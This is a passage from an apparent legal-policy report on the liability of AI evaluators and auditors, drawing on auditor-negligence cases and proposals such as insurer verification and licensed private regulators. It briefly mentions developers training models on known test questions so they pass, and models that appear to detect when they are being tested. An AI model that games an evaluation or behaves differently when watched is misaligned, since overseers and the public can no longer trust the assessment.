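John Coffee, another law professor, proposed a different limit. As Partnoy describes the plan, Coffee would also make gatekeepers other than lawyers strictly liable, but would cap what they owe at a multiple of the highest annual revenue they recently earned from the client. Ten times revenue is the usual example. Coffee doubted that assessors would compete to offer high percentages, because only four large accounting firms remained. He thought managers might even prefer an auditor with little to lose, since such an auditor would be easier to talk into risky accounting. He also feared that a percentage of very large damages could bankrupt an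 auditor.

Partnoy objected that Coffee's cap does not grow with the harm. In the figures he cites, the average audit fee was $1.3 million a year, so a cap of ten times that fee would be $13 million. The largest securities settlement, over fraud at Cendant, was $3.5 billion, and 5% of that would have been $175 million.

In ordinary cases, however, Partnoy's plan could be the much milder of the two. The average settlement in 2002 was $24.3 million, and 5% of that is about $1.2 million. An auditor who expected to pay $1.2 million for a miss would save only about $36,000 by making a check that costs $200,000.

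The table below applies the same check to the example evaluator. It assumes that a missed fault always causes a $300 million loss and that the developer pays all of it in damages.

| Rule | What the evaluator owes for a miss | Average saving from the check | Worth $200,000 to the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | $0 | $0 | No |
| Contract caps liability at the fee | $500,000 | $15,000 | No |
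| 1% of the developer's damages (Partnoy) | $3 million | $90,000 | No |
| Ten times revenue (Coffee) | $5 million | $150,000 | No |
| 5% of the developer's damages (Partnoy) | $15 million | $450,000 | Yes |
| The whole loss | $300 million | $9 million | Yes |

The check is well worth making for society, because it costs $200,000 and prevents $9 million of expected harm. Yet four of the six rules give the evaluator no financial reason to make it. The last row overstates the incentive, because an evaluator with $10 million of insurance and few other assets can't lose $300 million.

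Coffee's cap is ten times what the evaluator charges the developer, so evaluators that charge nothing, as some nonprofits do, would also owe no damages. Contracts could weaken either plan. Partnoy notes that banks selling new shares usually make the issuing company promise to cover any damages the banks have to pay. If a developer made the same promise to its evaluator, the evaluator would save no money by making the check.

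#### When liability drives out the wrong clients

Assessors who face more liability will charge more, and the higher price may put off honest clients first. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, explains why. Suppose an auditor knows that one of its ten clients is a fraud that will cost it $10 million in liability, but can't tell which one. It has to add $1 million to every bill. Five honest companies decide the audit isn't worth the price and leave. The auditor now has to recover the $10 million from the remaining five clients, so the extra charge rises to $2 million each, and more honest companies leave. The fraudster stays because it hopes to steal $20 million.

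*AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher 2026) reports that Hamdani also considers two other possible outcomes, that the whole market might collapse or that liability might not affect who takes part. Liability also has a benefit to weigh against these dangers, since it gives assessors a reason to monitor their clients and stop misconduct.

An assessor can match its fees to the risk only if it can tell good clients from bad ones. An evaluator that sees a model for only four weeks may have to charge a careful developer as much as a reckless one. An evaluator with staff inside the company for months could charge the reckless developer more or refuse to work for it. If the law required every large developer to have an audit, careful developers could not stop buying audits without giving up their business, but they would still be paying for the risks that others took.

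#### Weil's insurers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that the law require AI developers to carry liability insurance and that the insurers do the verifying, using their own specialists or outside evaluators. This would put the financial risk on a company that can afford it. An insurer would lose money on claims if it set the premium too low, and the developer would go elsewhere if the premium were too high.

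In the hospital example, an insurer that covered the developer for the full $300 million would save $9 million on average by paying for the $200,000 check, so it would want the check even if nobody could sue the evaluator. The evaluator would then work for a client that loses money when the report is wrong, whereas a developer that hires its own evaluator may simply want a favourable report.

Weil notes that fire insurers backed the American testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories when it began in 1894, because they needed honest advice about the dangers of electricity. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. He argues that this still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it could hurt, so they want a certificate they can trust. AI can hurt people who never chose to use it, such as the patient in the hospital example. Weil therefore prefers the model of the Insurance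 Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund to rate car safety.

Weil argues that insurers could price the risk even without a history of losses, as they did when they first covered satellites and nuclear reactors, by charging more where they are unsure. Charging more to a developer whose models are hard to evaluate would give it a reason to be more open. Policies would last a year, and the insurer would review the price after a major change, such as a new training run or a decision to let anyone download the model.

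Extreme catastrophes are a harder problem. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which no insurer could pay. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has little more reason to worry about it than a paid auditor does. Weil wants public oversight of these risks, and would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and accept liability for false ones. He also suggests that all leading developers might share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do.

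Weil expects that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and monitoring, would also make catastrophes less likely. This is plausible for dangers that also occur on a smaller scale, like cyberattacks, but less so for those that would produce no small claims for insurers to learn from. His plan also depends on developers being liable. If courts decided that only the attackers were responsible for the hospitals' losses, the developer's insurer would have nothing to pay and little reason to care about such attacks.

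### Assessors should be shielded

Even a careful assessor can face liability far larger than its fee. After making the extra check, the example evaluator still has a 2% chance of missing a fault that costs $300 million. If it had to pay for every miss, its expected loss would be $6 million per assessment, 12 times its $500,000 fee. It would have to charge about $6.5 million or turn the work down.

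Brundage and colleagues, who proposed the AI Assurance Levels, worry that auditors will turn down the riskiest systems, which most need independent assessment. They note that auditors usually have far less money than developers or insurers, and that an auditor's liability may be out of proportion to its part in the harm.

Supporters of liability can answer that a shield leaves the hospitals to bear the $6 million cost. Supporters of a shield would reply that the developer should pay, because it built the model and profits from it. The hospitals would recover their money that way only if they can successfully sue the developer and the developer has the money.

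#### Silence and over-warning

Liability could also make assessments less honest. Suppose an evaluator expects to pay $10 million if it misses a danger, but to lose only $100,000 worth of goodwill if it raises a false alarm. It would save money by warning whenever it put the chance of danger above about 1%. A model with a 2% chance of being dangerous would then get the same warning as one with a 60% chance, and developers and the public would probably learn to ignore both warnings. Langenbucher similarly expects that strict liability would lead cautious assessors to recommend more compliance work than is useful.

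A false alarm can lead to a lawsuit too. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that sues its auditor because an honest report caused a public backlash or a fall in the share price. An evaluator that fears lawsuits from both sides may publish nothing, or hedge until the report is useless. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists a related and well-known flaw: gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing.

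#### What the public expects

People often expect more from an assessment than it can deliver, which accountants call the "expectation gap". Investors may think an auditor will find every error in a company's accounts, but auditors have neither the mandate nor the investigative powers to do so. Langenbucher thinks the gap will be wider for AI, because consumers who know little about a system may treat any certificate as approval of the whole product, even if the assessor tested only for bias or checked only the documentation. If courts held assessors to what the public expected, assessors would have to pay damages for missing problems they had never agreed to look for.

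However, assessors are partly responsible for the gap. As Langenbucher observes, they tend to suggest that their tests cover more than they do. A complete shield from liability would protect an assessor that gave this false impression as fully as one that stated the limits of its tests on the first page.

#### Safe harbours for researchers

Independent researchers who test AI models without the developer's permission have a different legal problem. To find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, a researcher may have to ask it for that help, which the developer's terms of service usually forbid. The developer could then close the researcher's account or sue. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and co-authors asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they tested models in good faith and followed rules for disclosing their findings.

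Brundage and colleagues extended the idea to auditors two years later. Their safe harbour would protect people who tested a model under published rules, disclosed problems responsibly and did not misuse sensitive information. It would protect them from account suspensions as well as lawsuits. Developers could offer much of this protection without a new law by publishing a promise on their websites. Many software companies already make such promises to people who report security flaws.

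A promise from the developer would not protect a researcher from the hospitals, because it covers the act of testing and the hospitals would sue over the incorrect published conclusion. Protection against such claims would have to come from a law. Brundage and colleagues would support that protection only if the auditor had followed established best practices and either the developer or the auditor remained liable. The FRONTIER Act's immunity would leave the developer liable but would not depend on the auditor following best practices.

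### Licences, supervision and published methods should do most of the work

Langenbucher, a law professor in Frankfurt, argues that strict liability is a poor fit for AI assessors because their field has few settled rules. Accountants broadly agree on how to decide whether a company is a "going concern" (able to stay in business), but AI experts agree less on what makes a system "fair" or "explainable". An assessor could certify a system as fair and turn out to be "wrong" only because experts later preferred another definition. New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit before using software to make hiring decisions, but Langenbucher notes that the law's measure of bias catches only some forms of discrimination.

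She adds that assessors often see only part of a system, so they may not be the ones who can prevent harm at the lowest cost. She also does not think reputation will keep them honest. New firms have little reputation to lose and may win clients by being lenient. Large accounting firms have a reputation to protect, but they may also want to sell consulting services to the developers they assess.

Under Langenbucher's alternative, assessors would publish their general methods and standards, and each assessed company would receive a short certificate or score. Readers could find out what an assessor had tested without learning the company's secrets. Assessors would also need accreditation and have to meet independence rules like those for notified bodies in the EU. Inside the company, they would deal with a committee similar to a board's audit committee, so that managers could not easily pressure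 them.

She accepts that this would require assessors to share methods that give them an advantage over competitors, and that the field might settle on poor methods too early. Another danger is that an AI developer that knows the test can train a model to pass it. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to look at, keep or train on test questions without the evaluator's consent. The evaluator could then publish its methods while keeping the questions secret.

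Published methods would also help people who want to sue, because an expert witness could compare what the example evaluator did with what other evaluators said they did. Openness might therefore make ordinary negligence claims against evaluators workable.

#### Supervising the assessors

Lawmakers have preferred supervision to strict liability before. After the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, the U.S. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors, and barred auditors from selling various consulting services to the companies they audit. After a similar scandal at the payments company Wirecard, Germany raised the limit on what a careless auditor could owe its client, and removed the limit for gross negligence. Langenbucher points out that neither country made auditors strictly liable to investors. Lawmakers may have chosen these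 reforms because they were easier to pass, so their choice is only weak evidence that supervision works better.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a nonprofit that could pay more than the government does, to help it compete with AI companies for staff. The government would have the final say over its standards. The body would inspect auditors' work, fine those that seriously broke the rules, and take away their accreditation if necessary. It could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and asking it to repeat the work. A repeat audit could expose an evaluator that had skipped obvious tests even if the model had not yet hurt anyone, whereas a lawsuit is possible only after harm has occurred.

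#### Private regulators and who chooses them

Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", which would give private organisations a larger role. As Weil describes the idea, governments would license private regulators and hold them accountable for safety, and AI developers would have to pay one of them for oversight. Dean Ball supports a version he calls "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. Fathom's model legislation for IVOs draws on Ball's version.

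They argue that legislators and government agencies know less about AI than the companies that build it, and that any detailed government rules would soon be out of date. Private regulators would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to improve their methods. The government would decide how safe AI should be, and the private regulators would work out how to reach that level.

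Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. A developer could look for the most lenient verifier, and verifiers would have a reason to be lenient if they wanted repeat business. He compares this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities could shop around for a favourable credit rating. He thinks a legal defence for certified developers, like the one in California's SB 813, would make the problem worse, because developers would do only what they needed to earn the certificate.

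Supporters of private regulators reply that the government could revoke the licence of any verifier that was too lenient. The verifier would then lose its whole business, which could easily cost it more than the $6.7 million in the deterrence calculation. Weil accepts that this threat would do some good. But to carry it out, the government would need experts who could challenge a verifier's technical judgement and withstand pressure from powerful companies, and he questions why a government with such experts would need private verifiers.

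Weil is right that the government would need its own experts, but it might not need very many. Checking a sample of audits takes far fewer people than doing them all. Sampling works well against a verifier that cuts corners. It works less well if every verifier uses the same flawed method, because a repeat audit would give the same wrong answer. It also does little to show which verifiers are good at predicting rare catastrophes.

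Another solution would be to stop developers from choosing their verifiers. A public body could assign a verifier to each developer and pay for the work with a charge on the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues do not settle on a particular system, but they called for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. (Their paper lists both Weil and Ball as contributors, though it warns that contributors do not necessarily agree with all of it.)

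Weil's own plan would still need public supervision. Regulators would have to check that insurers had enough money to pay claims, and to watch for catastrophes too large to insure. The example evaluator could therefore end up working for an insurer, under a government licence, with some legal protection for careful work.

### Questions that divide the three views

Which remedy deserves the most weight depends on six questions, and other kinds of assessors have already faced all of them.

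- Who may sue? If only clients can sue, assessors can limit their liability by contract and have less need of a shield. If every reader or victim can sue, one mistake could bankrupt an assessor.
- What counts as careless? If courts can reliably tell a careless assessment from an unlucky one, ordinary negligence law may be enough. If they can't, the choice is between making assessors pay for bad luck and relying on someone other than a court to judge their work.
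- Did the assessor's words cause the harm? A report does damage only through what people do after reading or hearing about it. If claimants can rarely prove that connection, the threat of a lawsuit will not deter many assessors.
- Do public bodies deserve different treatment? A private evaluator can raise its price or refuse a risky job. A public weather service can't charge each listener for the risk of a lawsuit or stop forecasting storms.
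- Does bodily injury change the answer? An investor can read a report's disclaimers and decide not to rely on it. The patient in the hospital example had no such choice.
- Does liability improve assessments, and can assessors pay? The deterrence calculation assumes that assessors respond to liability by checking more carefully. They could instead add disclaimers, exaggerate risks or leave the business, and those that stay may not have enough money to compensate the people they harm.

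## Who may sue: the law of auditors' negligence

A company hires an auditor to check its accounts, then shows the auditor's opinion to banks, suppliers and investors, who have no contract with the auditor. If the auditor was careless, the company can sue for breach of contract or negligence. Courts have disagreed for about a century over whether these third parties can sue too.

### Ultramares and the fear of unlimited liability

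Fred Stern & Co. needed large loans to import rubber. According to the 1931 ruling in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, published by Justia, the company's auditors, Touche, Niven & Co., knew this and knew that Stern would show its certified balance sheet to banks and other outsiders. They supplied 32 numbered copies. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1 million, but Stern was insolvent. Its managers had disguised the insolvency, and the auditors missed a paper trail that would have exposed the deception.

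Ultramares, a finance company, relied on the balance sheet when it made Stern three unsecured loans totalling $165,000. Stern went bankrupt, and Ultramares sued the auditors, who had never heard its name in connection with the audit. A jury found the auditors negligent, but New York's highest court set the verdict aside. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that if accountants owed ordinary care to every reader, one mistake could expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

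An auditor could hardly set a sensible fee on those terms. When Touche handed over the 32 copies, it couldn't know whether a reader would rely on one to lend $10,000 or $10 million, how long the copies would circulate, or how many people would see them.

Cardozo had reached the opposite result nine years earlier, in *Glanzer v. Shepard*. A seller of beans asked a public weigher to certify their weight and give the buyer a copy. The weigher got it wrong and had to reimburse the buyer for the overpayment, despite having been hired by the seller. The certificate was meant for one known buyer in one known sale, so the weigher could foresee how much a mistake might cost.

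*Ultramares* left dishonest auditors open to fraud claims. EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors* quotes Cardozo limiting auditors' protection to cases of "only honest blunder", with no reckless misstatement or insincere opinion. He sent the fraud claim back for a new trial because a jury might decide that the auditors had certified the accounts without believing them. Gross negligence is not fraud in itself, but a jury can treat it as evidence that an auditor did not believe its own opinion. An AI evaluator that reported results for tests it had not run could face a fraud claim even from readers it had no dealings with.

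### Three American rules

#### Near-privity

Lawyers call the relationship between the parties to a contract "privity". New York lets an outsider sue a careless auditor only if their relationship came close to this. In *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985), its highest court set three conditions:

- The auditor knew that the accounts would serve a particular purpose.
- The auditor knew that a particular party was meant to rely on them for that purpose.
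- The auditor did something that linked it to that party and showed it understood the reliance.

The court decided two lenders' claims together. One lender lost, having alleged only that the auditor knew, or should have known, that the lender was relying on the accounts. The other alleged that the auditor had met with it and spoken to it often about the audits, and the court let its claim go ahead.

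Lenders in later cases found the third condition hard to meet. *Economic Harm* describes a lender who phoned an auditor near the end of an audit and was told that no problems had come up. The court rejected the lender's claim because otherwise any lender could make an auditor its insurer just by phoning. In another case, an auditor sent the accounts directly to a lender at the client's request, but this did not meet the condition either.

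#### Foreseeability

New Jersey's supreme court took a much broader view in *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983), where the plaintiffs had acquired shares in reliance on fraudulent accounts. It held that an auditor owes a duty to everyone it should reasonably foresee will receive the accounts from the company for a proper business purpose. The judges saw no reason to treat accountants better than manufacturers, who were already liable for dangerous products to people they had no contract with. They expected auditors to respond by working more carefully, buying insurance and passing the cost on to clients.

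Wisconsin's supreme court adopted a similar rule the same year. It argued that credit would become more expensive if lenders had to bear the losses from bad audits or hire their own accountants.

Even the New Jersey rule let investors sue only if they got the accounts from the company, which excluded anyone who got the same accounts from a stockbroker. In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992), the California Supreme Court objected that both kinds of investor are equally foreseeable and that the auditor has no control over which of them the company gives the accounts to. Few states followed New Jersey, whose legislature moved the state closer to New York's rule in 1995.

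#### Section 552

Most American courts that have considered the question follow a middle course set out in section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 552, someone who carelessly supplies false information for use in business is liable only to members of a limited group that the supplier intended to guide, or knew the client intended to guide. The supplier is also liable only for losses from a transaction that they knew the information would influence, or from one substantially like it.

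An auditor can owe a duty to a claimant whose name it does not know. If a client says it will use the accounts to borrow $50,000 from a bank it has not chosen yet, the auditor owes a duty to whichever bank makes the loan. But if the auditor took the work on the understanding that only Bank B would see the accounts, it owes no duty to Bank A. It also owes no duty to Bank B if that bank buys a $250,000 stake in the client instead of lending it $50,000, because that is a different and much larger risk.

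The Massachusetts case *Nycal v. KPMG* (1998) shows how narrow an auditor's duty to investors can be. Nycal paid $16 million in cash and $18 million in its own stock for about 35% of Gulf Resources, whose annual report contained KPMG's audit opinion. Gulf filed for bankruptcy about two years later, and the investment became worthless. The court held that KPMG owed Nycal no duty of care because it had first heard of the deal a few days before closing, long after it finished the audit. Nycal argued that this rule rewards auditors for staying ignorant, but the court said an auditor cannot escape liability by deliberately ignoring what it would otherwise have known.

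### Why California rejected foreseeability

*Bily* gives the fullest defence of the middle course. Osborne Computer, which made an early portable computer, had sales of $10 million a month by autumn 1982. Arthur Young gave a clean opinion on its 1982 accounts, which showed a profit of $69,000 on sales of more than $68 million. Investors put in money ahead of a planned stock market listing, but Osborne had trouble manufacturing a new model, lost customers to IBM's computer, and filed for bankruptcy in September 1983.

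The investors' expert found more than 40 faults in the audit and argued that the small profit was really a loss of over $3 million. An auditor at Arthur Young had found $1.3 million in unrecorded liabilities and suggested warning Osborne's board about weak controls, but his superiors did not warn the board. The jury rejected the claims of fraud and negligent misrepresentation but found the firm professionally negligent and awarded the investors about $4.3 million. The California Supreme Court reversed that award.

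The judges thought such liability would be out of proportion to an auditor's fault. A company's managers write the accounts and decide who sees them, but by the time of a lawsuit the company is usually bankrupt and the auditor is the only defendant with money. The judges also doubted that the audit had caused the investors' losses, because the investors were eager to invest in a fast-growing company and a $3 million loss on $68 million of sales might not have deterred them.

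They also pointed out that lenders and investors can protect themselves. A bank can hire its own accountant, charge more interest, demand security for the loan, or insist that the audit be done for its benefit.

Finally, the judges were not convinced that more liability would produce better audits. If investors sue whenever a company fails, a careful auditor may be little safer than a careless one and so gain little from extra work. Auditors might also stop accepting young companies in risky industries as clients. The judges noted that nobody had shown them data to support the New Jersey court's more hopeful prediction. But they had no data for their own prediction either, so this argument is weaker than the one about self-protection.

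*Bily* also held that only the client can sue over the quality of the audit work. Outsiders who meet the conditions of section 552 can sue for negligent misrepresentation, the American name for negligent misstatement, but they must point to a false statement in the auditor's opinion. Applied to AI, this rule would stop an outsider from suing over sloppy tests if the evaluator's published conclusion happened to be true.

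### Caparo and the purpose of an audit

England's leading case is *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electrical company, and then took over the company. The audited accounts showed a profit of about £1.3 million. Caparo sued the auditors, claiming that Fidelity had lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords ruled that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, even if they had been careless.

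The judges said that a new duty of care requires foreseeable harm, a close enough relationship between the two sides (which lawyers call "proximity"), and that it be fair, just and reasonable to impose the duty. Caparo's claim failed for lack of proximity. In cases about statements, the person who made the statement must normally have known that it would reach the claimant, or a group that included the claimant, in connection with a particular kind of transaction, and that the claimant was likely to rely on it.

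The Lords concluded that Parliament requires companies to have audits so that shareholders, acting together, can supervise the directors, not to help anyone choose investments. Caparo already owned Fidelity shares when it received the accounts, but this made no difference because it had used the accounts to decide to buy more.

### One lender under four rules

Suppose a wholesaler gives a bank its audited accounts, and the bank then lends it $2 million. The auditor had carelessly missed that half the stock did not exist, and the wholesaler goes bankrupt. The auditor never disclaimed responsibility to outsiders. The table shows whether the auditor owed the bank a duty of care, depending on what the auditor knew before signing.

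| Rule | The auditor knew of no planned loan | It knew the accounts would support a $2 million bank loan, but not which bank would lend | It met the bank and discussed how the bank would use the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-privity (*Credit Alliance*) | Auditor wins | Auditor wins | Bank wins |
| Section 552 (*Bily*) | Auditor wins | Bank wins | Bank wins |
| *Caparo* | Auditor wins | Bank probably wins | Bank wins |
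| Foreseeability (*Rosenblum*) | Bank wins | Bank wins | Bank wins |

The English result in the middle column is less certain because the auditor might show that it reasonably expected the bank to make its own enquiries. In every cell where the bank wins, it must still prove that it would not have lent if the accounts had been accurate.

New York's rule seems too strict for the case in the middle column. The auditor knew the size of the loan, so its liability was not indeterminate, and it could have raised its fee or refused the work. The California Supreme Court similarly criticized New York's judges for never explaining why the auditor must also have had dealings with the lender.

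### Which losses count

A claimant who was owed a duty may still recover only part of its loss. English judges often explain this with an example that Lord Hoffmann gave in a 1996 case about property valuers. A doctor carelessly tells a mountaineer that his knee is fit. The mountaineer goes on a climb he would have avoided had he known the truth, and is hurt in an accident unrelated to his knee. The doctor is not liable for the injury because it was not the kind of harm the advice was meant to prevent.

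The UK Supreme Court applied this idea in *Manchester Building Society v. Grant Thornton* (2021). The society lent to older homeowners at fixed interest rates and bought interest-rate swaps, contracts that protected it if market rates rose. In 2006 its auditor, Grant Thornton, wrongly advised it that hedge accounting would keep most swings in the swaps' value out of its reported results. Grant Thornton discovered the error in 2013. The corrected accounts showed that the society had too little capital to satisfy its regulator, so it had to close the swaps early, which cost it £32.7 million.

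Two lower courts refused to make Grant Thornton pay for this loss, largely because it came from a fall in market interest rates. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the society had asked for the advice to find out whether it had enough capital to hold the swaps, and it then ran short. The court halved the damages because the society's own managers had been too ambitious in buying such long swaps. After this and other deductions, the society received about £13.4 million.

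In *AssetCo v. Grant Thornton* (2020), the client supplied fire engines to the London fire brigade. Grant Thornton accepted that its audits for 2009 and 2010 had been negligent in several ways, but argued that an auditor should not have to pay for a client's trading losses just because the client stayed in business after a bad audit. English law generally protects auditors from such claims.

The judges distinguished AssetCo's losses from ordinary trading losses because its managers had been lying about the state of the business. A competent audit would have exposed the lies before the managers spent more of the company's money keeping it going, and catching that kind of dishonesty is one of the purposes of an audit. The High Court awarded AssetCo about £22 million after a 25% reduction for the company's own fault, and the Court of Appeal upheld most of the ruling.

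### When a disclaimer works

British auditors began adding disclaimers to their reports after a Scottish case in 2002. The Royal Bank of Scotland had sued Bannerman Johnstone Maclay, the auditors of one of its borrowers. The auditors knew that the bank's loan terms required the borrower to send it the audited accounts. The judge allowed the claim to proceed, partly because the auditors had not told the bank that it relied on the audit at its own risk. The disclaimers, known as "Bannerman clauses", typically state that the auditor accepts no responsibility to anyone except the company and its members.

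Such a clause protected the auditor in *Barclays Bank v. Grant Thornton* (2015). Barclays had lent money to a hotel group and claimed about £45 million after the group collapsed, saying it had relied on two Grant Thornton reports on the group's accounts. The disclaimer was easy to find near the top of a short report. English law enforces such disclaimers only if they are reasonable, and the judge had no doubt that this one was. He dismissed the claim without a trial because a large bank could be expected to read and understand the disclaimer.

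An auditor's later conduct can weaken its disclaimer. In *Amathus Drinks v. EAGK* (2023), the buyer of a company sued the company's auditor. The audit report contained a Bannerman clause, but the buyer argued that in later communications the auditor had taken responsibility for the accounts. The High Court refused to dismiss the claim before trial despite the clause, but it did not decide whether the auditor was liable.

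AI evaluators often brief people about their reports after publication. If a report disclaims responsibility to outsiders, the evaluator could undermine that disclaimer by telling a hospital group on a call that it can safely use the model. It would be safer to repeat the report's limits and suggest that the group commission its own tests.

### Experts named in a prospectus

American investors have a much stronger claim when a company sells shares to the public. The company must first file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over material errors in the registration statement. They can sue the accountants, engineers, appraisers and other professionals who agreed to be named as having prepared or certified part of it.

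Buyers do not have to prove that the expert was careless or, usually, that they read the expert's work. To escape liability, the expert must prove the due diligence defence, which reverses the burden of proof in an ordinary negligence case. A careful expert could therefore lose if it kept poor records of its work.

The California Supreme Court thought section 11 was compatible with its concern about unlimited liability. An expert is liable only for the part of the registration statement it agreed to vouch for, only people who acquire the registered shares can sue, and damages cannot exceed the amount of the offering. An expert can therefore estimate its maximum liability before it consents. But a leading AI developer's offering may be so large that this limit would give an evaluator little protection.

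Section 11 covers anyone "whose profession gives authority to a statement", and an evaluator could argue that AI evaluation is too new to count as such a profession. This defence would be less convincing if the developer had named the evaluator as an expert to win investors' trust. A better defence might be that the conclusion was an opinion. Under *Omnicare* (2015), a U.S. Supreme Court decision, a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if it leaves out important facts about how the speaker formed it. An evaluator that wrote "we believe the model is safe" without mentioning that the model often appeared to detect that it was being tested could be liable.

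Anthropic could have named outside evaluators as experts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares on Nasdaq. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An outside opinion on that danger would have been useful to investors.

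Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists consents from only two experts among the exhibits to Anthropic's October filing, both of them auditors. Section 11 applies to experts only if they consent, so no AI evaluator had taken on this liability in that filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will go ahead with embedded evaluators. But describing evaluators' work in a prospectus does not make them experts under section 11, and Anthropic itself would be liable for any false description.

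### NMC Health and other recent claims

The largest recent English case ended without a ruling. NMC Health ran hospitals in the Middle East and was one of the 100 biggest companies on the London stock market before it collapsed in 2020. It had misled investors about as much as $4 billion of debt. The administrators who took over the company sued EY for missing the fraud in its audits from 2012 to 2018. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the administrators alleged that senior managers had effectively kept two sets of books.

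The claimant was EY's own client, so EY's duty to it did not depend on *Caparo*. The parties disputed whether EY had been careless and what losses had resulted. EY denied the whole claim and, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports, said that a sophisticated fraud had duped its auditors.

The trial began in May 2025 and, according to City AM's *EY coughs up over £100m to settle NMC Health court conflict*, lasted 15 weeks. The two sides settled while the judge was still preparing her decision. ION Analytics' *NMC drops GBP 2.4bn English negligence claim against EY* reports that the administrators dropped the claim on 29 January 2026, with each side paying its own legal costs.

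The settlement terms were confidential, but in a later filing the administrators listed £105.5 million from settling legal claims. Bloomberg Tax's *EY Pays Over £100 Million to Settle NMC Health Legal Claim* (2026) reports that EY paid more than £100 million and did not admit liability. If EY paid the full £105.5 million, the administrators received about 4% of the £2.4 billion that ION Analytics says they claimed. A settlement this small suggests the administrators saw a serious risk of losing or of recovering only part of the loss, but it cannot show whether EY was careless.

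In November 2026 a court in Abu Dhabi found that NMC's founder, BR Shetty, had knowingly taken part in an eight-year fraud, according to Paul's *Abu Dhabi court finds NMC Health founder Dr BR Shetty liable* (2026). EconoTimes' *Abu Dhabi Court Finds NMC Leaders Liable for Fraudulent and Wrongful Trading* (2026) reports that the court took $5.397 billion as the starting point for what he and another former leader must pay, but has not yet fixed either man's share. The ruling is consistent with EY's account that managers deceived it, but does not settle whether a competent auditor would have detected the deception.

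A much smaller case did reach judgment in 2026. The Wine Enterprise Investment Scheme raised about £4.24 million from investors, and its two directors ran it as what the High Court called a Ponzi-style fraud. Its auditor, Crowe, was negligent for seven years, but the company recovered only a little over £100,000, according to Solicitors Journal's *Wine Enterprise Investment Scheme v Crowe UK*. One difficulty was that Crowe could have warned only the directors, who were committing the fraud.

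The same difficulty could arise when an AI evaluator reports only to a developer's managers. If the managers already knew about a danger and meant to release the model anyway, a correct report might have changed nothing. A claim against the evaluator would be stronger if it also had to report to the developer's board or to a regulator that could have stopped the release.

### The example evaluator's client, investors and hospitals

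Assume now that the example evaluator was careless when it reported that the model gave no material help in attacking hospital networks.

#### The developer

The developer hired the evaluator, so it could sue under every rule. Its losses might include damages it had to pay the hospitals. If it commissioned the report to decide whether to release the model, those damages would be the kind of loss the report was meant to prevent, as in the building society's case. The developer could not recover sales it lost because a competitor released a better model. It also could not recover damages for an attack on a power grid if the evaluator had agreed to test only for attacks on hospitals.

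A court could reduce the award if the developer had ignored warning signs or withheld information. The contract might also cap the evaluator's liability, perhaps at its $500,000 fee.

#### The investors

The investors who read the report and lost money would probably lose their case in New York, California and England, because the evaluator did not prepare the report for a particular share sale and anyone could read it. They would have a stronger case if the developer had told the evaluator that it would use the report to raise, say, $200 million from a small group of venture funds. Section 552 would then probably protect the funds that took part, and *Caparo* might too. New York would also require direct dealings between the funds and the evaluator.

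The judges in *Bily* stressed that the client decides who sees the auditor's opinion. That argument is weaker for AI evaluators, who often publish reports on their own websites. But publishing to everyone also creates the indeterminate class of readers that worried Cardozo. A court that followed section 552 would probably still reject a reader's claim, because internet users are not a limited group.

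Investors could sue more easily if they had bought shares in a public offering and the evaluator had consented to be named as an expert in the prospectus. Without that consent, their main federal claim would be securities fraud, and the U.S. Supreme Court has held that this claim requires more than ordinary negligence.

#### The hospitals' lost income

If the hospitals never read the report, they did not rely on it, so a claim for negligent misstatement over their lost income fails even under New Jersey's old foreseeability rule. They could sue for ordinary negligence instead, but courts rarely allow such claims for pure economic loss. The damage to the hospitals' equipment and the patient's death are physical harm, so they raise different questions.

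Suppose instead that the developer ordered the report to reassure 20 hospital groups it wanted to sell the model to, and the evaluator knew this. The groups then connected the model to their networks because of the report's conclusion. Section 552 would probably allow their claims, because they would be a limited group relying on the report in the kind of transaction that the evaluator had in mind. They would still have to show that the attack succeeded because they had connected the model, since criminals could also have used the model from outside their networks.

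The self-protection argument in *Bily* would apply to these buyers, who could have run their own tests or demanded a warranty from the developer. A hospital that never bought the model and learned of the report only after the attack could not have protected itself by contract, but it would still lose because it had not relied on the report.

Laws that require audits might change this result. Under a separate provision of Section 552, people with a public duty to supply information are liable to everyone the duty is meant to benefit. Hospitals could argue that an auditor working under Illinois's SB 315 has such a duty and that the law is meant to protect institutions like theirs from dangerous AI. But the provision covers only losses in transactions that the duty was meant to protect, and a cyberattack is not a transaction in any ordinary sense. The argument would be stronger for a hospital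 that had checked the required audit before buying the model.

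## When a wrong assessment is a careless one: the credit rating lawsuits

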